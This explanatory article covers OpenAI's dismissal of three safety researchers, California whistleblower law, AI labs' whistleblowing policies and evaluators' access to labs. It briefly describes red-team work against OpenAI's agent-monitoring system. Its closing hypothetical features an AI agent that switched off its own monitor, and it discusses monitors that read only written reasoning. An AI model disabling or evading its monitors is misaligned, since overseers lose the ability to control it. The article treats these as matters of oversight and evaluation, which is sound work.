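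Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, sees a pattern in which the company gives vague explanations and waits for people to forget. Three disputed episodes in 30 months justify more scrutiny, but they are weaker evidence of retaliation than they look because so many of OpenAI's safety staff criticise the company. If most people on a team are critics, most people dismissed from it will be critics, even if their criticism played no part. It would be more useful to compare them with employees who mishandled information to a similar degree and had never criticised the company, but only OpenAI has that data.

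### How an employee proves retaliation

Employers in California can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so the lack of a written explanation is not illegal in itself. An employee who claims retaliation must show that they did something the law protects, that the employer knew about it, and that the employer harmed them at least partly because of it.

The three researchers can easily show knowledge and harm, since OpenAI says it knew about and valued their concerns, and it fired them. Protected activity is much harder to show. Their contacts with METR and Greenblatt probably don't qualify under the whistleblower statutes, so the researchers would do better to rely on what they said to managers, executives and the board.

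SB 53 could cover those internal warnings if the researchers had the safety duties it requires and reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking that law or creating a catastrophic danger. Balesni and Korbak may be able to show this, since a model that evades its developer's control is one of the dangers the law lists. But Balesni's proposal was partly about designs that companies might adopt in future, and OpenAI would argue that he was recommending a policy rather than reporting a danger. Wang's role as a programme manager makes her position less certain.

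If a court finds that something they said was protected, the result could depend on who has to prove the reason for the dismissals.

Many federal employment claims follow *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), in which the Supreme Court considered an aircraft company's refusal to rehire a mechanic and civil rights activist who had joined a protest blocking roads to its plant. California courts also use this approach for some wrongful dismissal claims outside the whistleblower statutes. It has three steps:

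1. The employee presents a basic case, for example by showing that the dismissal came soon after a protected complaint.
2. The employer offers evidence of a lawful reason. It doesn't have to persuade the court that this was the real one.
3. The employee must prove that the stated reason is a pretext and that retaliation was the real cause.

An employee can prove pretext by showing that the employer changed its explanation, ignored its own procedures or treated others more leniently for the same conduct. Proving that the employer made a mistake is usually not enough. If OpenAI honestly believed that Korbak had leaked secrets, it could win under *McDonnell Douglas* even if he had leaked nothing.

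California's whistleblower statute is more favourable to employees. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, they need to prove only that protected activity was a contributing factor, even if there were others. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 uses the same rule for AI staff. California also presumes retaliation under section 1102.5 when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure, although the employer can rebut this. For a dismissal on 1 October, the presumption covers disclosures made on or after 3 July.

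California's Supreme Court explained the difference in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, had reported that his supervisor told him to mix unpopular paints to the wrong colour so that the company could avoid buying them back. PPG dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal trial judge applied *McDonnell Douglas* and ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that this reason was a pretext. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have used section 1102.6, under which an employee can win without disproving the employer's reason.

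Suppose, for example, that a jury is certain Korbak's protected warnings contributed to his dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI would have dismissed him over Signal alone. He would probably lose under *McDonnell Douglas*, because he has not shown that he would have kept his job without the retaliation. Under California's test, OpenAI would lose, because it needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Courts put no percentage on that standard, but it requires the claim to be highly probable, and 60% is well short of that.

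### Both tests and the public record

| Question | *McDonnell Douglas* | California's contributing-factor test | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the employee show first? | A basic case of retaliation | Protected activity contributed to the dismissal | Dismissal within weeks of internal warnings; protection uncertain |
| What must OpenAI do next? | Offer evidence of a lawful reason | Prove it would have dismissed them anyway, to a high standard | General references to policy violations, with no policy or evidence published |
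| Who must prove the real reason at the end? | The employee | Mostly OpenAI | Signal use agreed; leaks denied; Wang's stated reason unclear |

On the public evidence, OpenAI would have the advantage under *McDonnell Douglas*. Breaking an information policy is a lawful reason for dismissal, and the researchers have not shown that the company invented that reason. Under California's test, the researchers would first have to prove that a protected warning contributed to their dismissals. If they did, the burden would shift to OpenAI, and its public statements would fall far short of meeting it. The company would have to produce the policies, the results of its investigation and evidence of how it had treated similar cases.

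Their individual claims also differ. Korbak admits using a channel that OpenAI says it had not approved, which helps the company, but his contact with METR was plainly part of his job. Balesni's case depends heavily on the permission he says he had. Wang has the best evidence of pretext, because OpenAI's spokeswoman seemed to withdraw the reason the company had given Wang. But her link to protected activity may be the weakest, because her best-known advocacy was for pacing AI development, an idea Altman endorsed after Coxon's resignation.

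These records would do most to decide the matter:

- OpenAI's rules on outside contacts and messaging apps, with the dates of any changes between July and October;
- the permission Balesni received, and any limits on it;
- METR's access agreement and Greenblatt's contract, which should show what each could see and discuss;
- the surviving Signal messages, including any copies Greenblatt kept;
- the investigators' report and their notes of the phone examinations;
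- Wang's requests to the IT department, the access logs for the inbox and her message to the executive;
- messages among the people who decided on the dismissals, especially any that mention the researchers' criticism;
- records of other employees who used Signal for work or mishandled information, and what OpenAI did about them.

OpenAI probably holds most of these records. The researchers could publish some of their own messages without waiting for a lawsuit, although labs' standard confidentiality agreements would limit what they could reveal. A written permission for Balesni would be the most useful, because it could show whether his contact with Greenblatt was authorised, and it could do so without disclosing anything about a model's design.

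### Effects on the staff who stayed

The three say their dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that people at OpenAI were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, and Wang worried that employees would not tell auditors what was really happening. Pamela Mishkin, another former employee, said the dismissals would discourage dissent. The fear is plausible, since few people would risk their job by guessing what an unwritten rule allows. But these reports come from the three and from people who had already left. Mowshowitz noted that current OpenAI staff had not commented. Their silence could reflect fear or an ordinary instruction not to discuss a personnel matter.

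Resignations are not clear evidence either. David Robinson left OpenAI around the time of the dismissals and criticised its risk culture, but Mediafax doesn't report that he resigned because of them.

Staff kept talking to the press. In late November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI employees thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The report did not name the employees. Staff may have become more careful about open, approved conversations while still talking anonymously to reporters, which would put OpenAI's secrets at greater risk than the contacts it was investigating.

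Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, the new assessors, may not hear from frightened employees. If staff who are not on an approved list contact the team, it must bring the company in before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

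## Rules a lab can write for outside contact

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors, Hindustan Times reported. Labs have policies on raising concerns, but these mostly cover reports to managers and regulators. A researcher who wants to show a test result to an evaluator will find little in them about whom to ask, how long an answer should take or which messaging app to use.

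### Whistleblowing policies at five labs

Of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only OpenAI has published a general whistleblowing policy. OpenAI (2026) issued the current 13-page version in January. Anthropic has published its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, but keeps a broader policy on breaches of law and company rules private. Google points to its public code of conduct but does not let outsiders read its internal whistleblowing policies. Meta shows its full policy only to its own personnel. xAI has not published a policy, but it has said that staff can report "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

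Most of what outsiders know about the unpublished policies comes from the companies' answers to surveys, including the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google and xAI last answered in detail in 2025, and Meta in 2026. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns on AI risk and has received a subpoena from OpenAI. Readers can check its findings about OpenAI and Anthropic against the published policies, but they have to take the other companies' answers on trust.

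| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Only on its safety framework | Code of conduct only | Summary only | No |
| Whom it covers | Staff, contractors and others who provide services | Staff, board members, contractors, research partners | Staff, contractors, suppliers, research partners | Staff, contractors, suppliers, research partners | Not stated |
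| Which concerns count | Misconduct, and safety concerns that break no rule | Breaches of the safety framework; the private policy covers the rest | Breaches of law or the safety framework, other safety concerns, misleading claims | The same as Google | Breaches of law |
| Who can receive a report | Managers, Compliance, Legal, HR, any public authority | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Board, Compliance, Legal, HR, regulators | For a planned AI channel, the chief AI officer and the alignment and risk director | Managers, Legal, HR, regulators |
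| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside company's system | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, in the planned channel | Yes, without specified safeguards |
| Investigation | Deadlines for misconduct, none for safety concerns | No timetable found | Appears to promise an outcome within 90 days | No timetable found | No timetable |
| Appeal | None | None found | Limited | None found | None found |
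| Former staff | Only in the EU | Yes, without limits | Yes, with fewer channels | Yes | Not stated |

OpenAI handles a report about an unsafe model less formally than a report about fraud. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two working days and give an update within 30 days. If the report is about a gap in safety testing, the Compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. This makes some sense, because researchers disagree in good faith about risk and an investigator cannot settle every argument. But an employee who believes that the right people had all the facts and still chose badly cannot take the complaint any further inside the company.

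The Future of Life Institute scored the policies out of 10 in July 2026. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports on time, although the deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct. It gave OpenAI no marks for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy offers it. The institute gave zero wherever it found no information, so a low score can mean that a policy is poor or that it isn't public.

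The survey answers can be misleading about outside contact. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose "Full" when asked whether they protect staff who go to regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups if internal channels fail. But outside the EU, OpenAI's written policy protects only reports to public authorities, and the institute gave Anthropic zero for protecting disclosure to the media. A researcher who relied on those answers before calling a reporter could lose their job.

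OpenAI's policy is also relevant to the October 2026 dismissals, because it lists "using non-approved communication channels" as misconduct. The company had adopted that wording more than eight months earlier, which helps its case. But the policy does not identify the approved channels or explain how to get one approved. The teams it suggests for misconduct reports include Global Security Investigations, which questioned the three researchers, so an employee who wanted to ask whether an old chat with an evaluator had broken a rule would do better to ask a lawyer first.

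OpenAI's policy protects former staff only where EU law requires it, but their confidentiality agreements still forbid them to reveal trade secrets. OpenAI reminds them of this restriction in its introduction to an earlier version of the policy.

### The campaign to make the policies public

On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It had more than 35 signatories, including academics and former lab staff. OpenAI was then the only frontier lab that had published its policy, according to WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations that backed the campaign.

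AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of openness. At Level 0, a company discloses that it has a policy and perhaps gives a hotline number. At Level 1, it publishes the whole policy, including whom it protects, how investigations work, how long they take and how to appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation and how many people left after reporting. AIWI rates only how much a company reveals, so a company with very poor results could still reach Level 2 by publishing them.

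AIWI's best argument is that many insiders do not know or trust their own company's system. One said in AIWI's survey that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another former insider reported that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. Staff can read a public policy at home without alerting anyone. AIWI is also right that these policies contain procedures, not trade secrets. Publishing statistics requires more care, because a small lab that reported "one complaint about model testing" might identify the person who complained.

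The companies' responses varied widely. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's Karl Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Neither Meta nor Alphabet answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

Anthropic published its policy on safety-framework breaches in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised Anthropic as the first lab to publish such a policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That is a little generous because SB 53 took effect two weeks later, though the law didn't require Anthropic to publish the policy. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well staff complied with the policy, and in February 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

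OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with the 13-page one in January 2026. AIWI had already sent the company a critique, though OpenAI said it was revising the policy anyway. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the company had at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI still wanted an appeal process, clearer independence from Legal and senior executives, and a no-retaliation promise that staff could enforce. AIWI also noted that the policy did not commit to the monthly updates SB 53 requires.

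By June 2026, Google, Meta and xAI had still not published full policies, and no lab had reached Level 2. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. Companies that prefer internal channels to new laws have a particular reason to publish evidence that those channels work.

AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before making a serious internal report. It cites figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers who went to the SEC had first reported internally, but people who reported internally made up 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. The two figures describe different groups, and a company can hardly punish a report it doesn't know about, but they are still a good reason to get advice before telling the employer.

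### What METR can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

Koch and his co-writers noted that on 12 September 2026 Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea". Two weeks later Brockman signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump described the commitments as "morally binding". Koch and his co-writers objected that under a voluntary system a company can share what it likes and hide the rest.

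In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it would give METR's staff employee-like access, with company hardware, office space and the use of internal tools and systems. Anthropic told employees they should share information with METR, except in certain categories it considered likely to leak, including model architectures. It does not appear to have published the full list of exceptions.

Under this arrangement, an Anthropic employee can assume that sharing is allowed unless the information is in an excluded category, while an employee at most companies has to assume that everything is secret. That should make ordinary conversations much easier. But the exclusions cover model architecture, which is one of the subjects an evaluator most needs to understand because it affects how much of a model's reasoning people can read. METR could test whether a monitor catches bad behaviour without seeing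 the model's architecture, but it would have more trouble explaining why the monitor failed or predicting whether the next model would be worse.

OpenAI ran a smaller pilot in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch its own AI agents misbehaving. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published an account on 22 October. A METR employee had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, with similar results.

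METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. OpenAI does not seem to have given detailed public reasons. Some redactions would be easy to defend, since describing an unfixed flaw in a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misbehaving model. But a company could give the same reason for removing an embarrassing finding, and readers of the published account could not tell which kind of finding had been removed.

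Anthropic has also withheld evidence. On 5 November METR published its review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's August risk report, and concluded that the company had understated how much its progress was speeding up. In a separate assessment that day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion, but readers could not examine most of the best evidence for it.

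In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluator METR credited the four participating labs with allowing it more editorial independence than in its previous work. The labs could still withhold private evidence, which matters because a company can weaken a report by removing the facts that make it convincing. An access agreement should at least require the report to show where the company has cut something, give a general reason for each cut, and state whether the evaluator thinks the missing material changes the conclusion.

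Labs also have to trust METR's security. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the nonprofit tests or audits its security at least once a year and regularly reviews who has access to what. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. The incidents show that an evaluator with a lab's secrets is a target, though METR was willing to disclose them.

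### A model rule in six steps

A lab's rule should begin by listing what staff can do without permission: talk to their own lawyer, report to regulators and lawmakers, discuss working conditions with colleagues, use published facts and express opinions. A rule that seemed to require approval for legally protected contacts could be unlawful. The steps below apply to other exchanges of company information, and the costs given for them are invented.

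1. **Classify the information.** Staff can share open material with anyone. They can share evaluator material, such as test results and incident logs, with approved contacts once a reviewer agrees. Restricted material, such as model designs and unfixed security flaws, needs special permission. Labelling might take each researcher two hours a month. People will probably label too much as restricted, because nobody gets into trouble for being too careful. To discourage this, the lab can demand a written reason for each restricted label and let the label expire after six months unless someone renews it.

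2. **Name the approved contacts and channels.** Each entry should give a person, an organisation, a subject, a messaging system and an end date. An entry for Greenblatt as METR's contractor on the Hugging Face logs would have made it clear that discussing model designs with him needed separate approval. The lab has to pay for security checks on each organisation. The list could also shrink to groups that never embarrass the company, so staff should be able to nominate others and get a written answer.

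3. **Set a deadline for permission.** A reviewer gets 24 hours for an urgent request and five working days for any other. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the employee may send evaluator material but not restricted material. Twenty requests a week at 45 minutes each would take 15 hours of reviewers' time, and someone would have to be on call at weekends. Reviewers may start refusing anything difficult just before the deadline. The lab should count refusals and report them to the board.

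4. **Keep a record.** The lab stores the request, the decision and a copy of what the employee sent. This protects an employee who had permission as well as a company that refused it. It also creates a list of everyone who talks to outsiders, which a resentful manager could misuse or a court could order the lab to produce. If staff fear the list, they will make private phone calls instead. Only the reviewers should have routine access, and the lab should delete old records on a fixed schedule unless it expects a lawsuit.

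5. **Give written reasons for discipline.** The lab identifies the rule, the date, the conduct and the evidence. If the details would reveal a secret, it can show them to the employee's lawyer under a confidentiality agreement. Dismissals will take longer, and the reasons may help the employee sue. Company lawyers will be tempted to write something as vague as "breach of trust". The rule should therefore require them to cite wording that was in force when the conduct happened. The lab can suspend an employee's access in the meantime if there is a real danger of a leak.

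6. **Send disputes outside the management line.** An outside lawyer and an outside technical expert hear appeals over both permission and discipline. At 15 hours each and $600 an hour, a dispute would cost $18,000. Reviewers who hope for reappointment may favour the company, so each should serve a single fixed term, and staff should have a say in choosing them. Companies will resist giving outsiders the final word on a dismissal. If a lab overrules them, it should at least have to explain itself to the board in writing.

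### An incident log with a 48-hour deadline

Suppose a researcher at a lab with this rule is investigating an AI agent that switched off its own monitor. At 10 a.m. on Monday, the researcher asks to send the 600-line log to an approved evaluator, who must finish a report by 10 a.m. on Wednesday. One line records how many times the model runs through the same layers before it writes a word, which is a restricted design detail. The rest of the log is evaluator material.

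The researcher marks the line and files an urgent request. By 2 p.m. the reviewer has confirmed that the evaluator's contact is approved for incident logs, and proposed replacing the number with a note that the lab has withheld a design detail. The reviewer also asks an engineer to look for other clues to the number. The engineer finds that a rival could estimate it from the log's precise timings, because a model that repeats its layers more often takes longer to produce each word. The reviewer rounds the timings to make that harder.

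The reviewer approves the edited log at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, an hour before the 24-hour limit. The researcher sends it through the approved workspace, which keeps a copy. The evaluator has 25 hours to use it.

The researcher still thinks the evaluator needs the number. The monitor read only the model's written reasoning, and the number would help show how much reasoning the monitor could not read. The two outside reviewers hear the dispute on Tuesday afternoon and decide that one person from the evaluator may look at the number on a lab computer at 8 a.m. on Wednesday, without copying it. The evaluator can then report that the model's design made the monitor less effective and that the lab withheld the exact figure. Even that statement reveals a little about the design to competitors, so the outside reviewers have to judge whether the safety finding justifies the disclosure.

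Under Anthropic's October arrangement, the researcher could probably have shared most of the log without this procedure, but the number would have fallen under the exclusion for model architectures. At OpenAI, what the researcher could share would depend on the terms of the researcher's permission and the evaluator's contract.

The procedure would have worked less well if the reviewer had ignored the request. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday the researcher could have removed the marked line and sent everything else, including the timings that revealed the number. A researcher in a hurry is unlikely to notice such a clue. The lab could reduce the risk by requiring a second engineer to check any file sent without the reviewer's answer, but that engineer would also have to be available on time.
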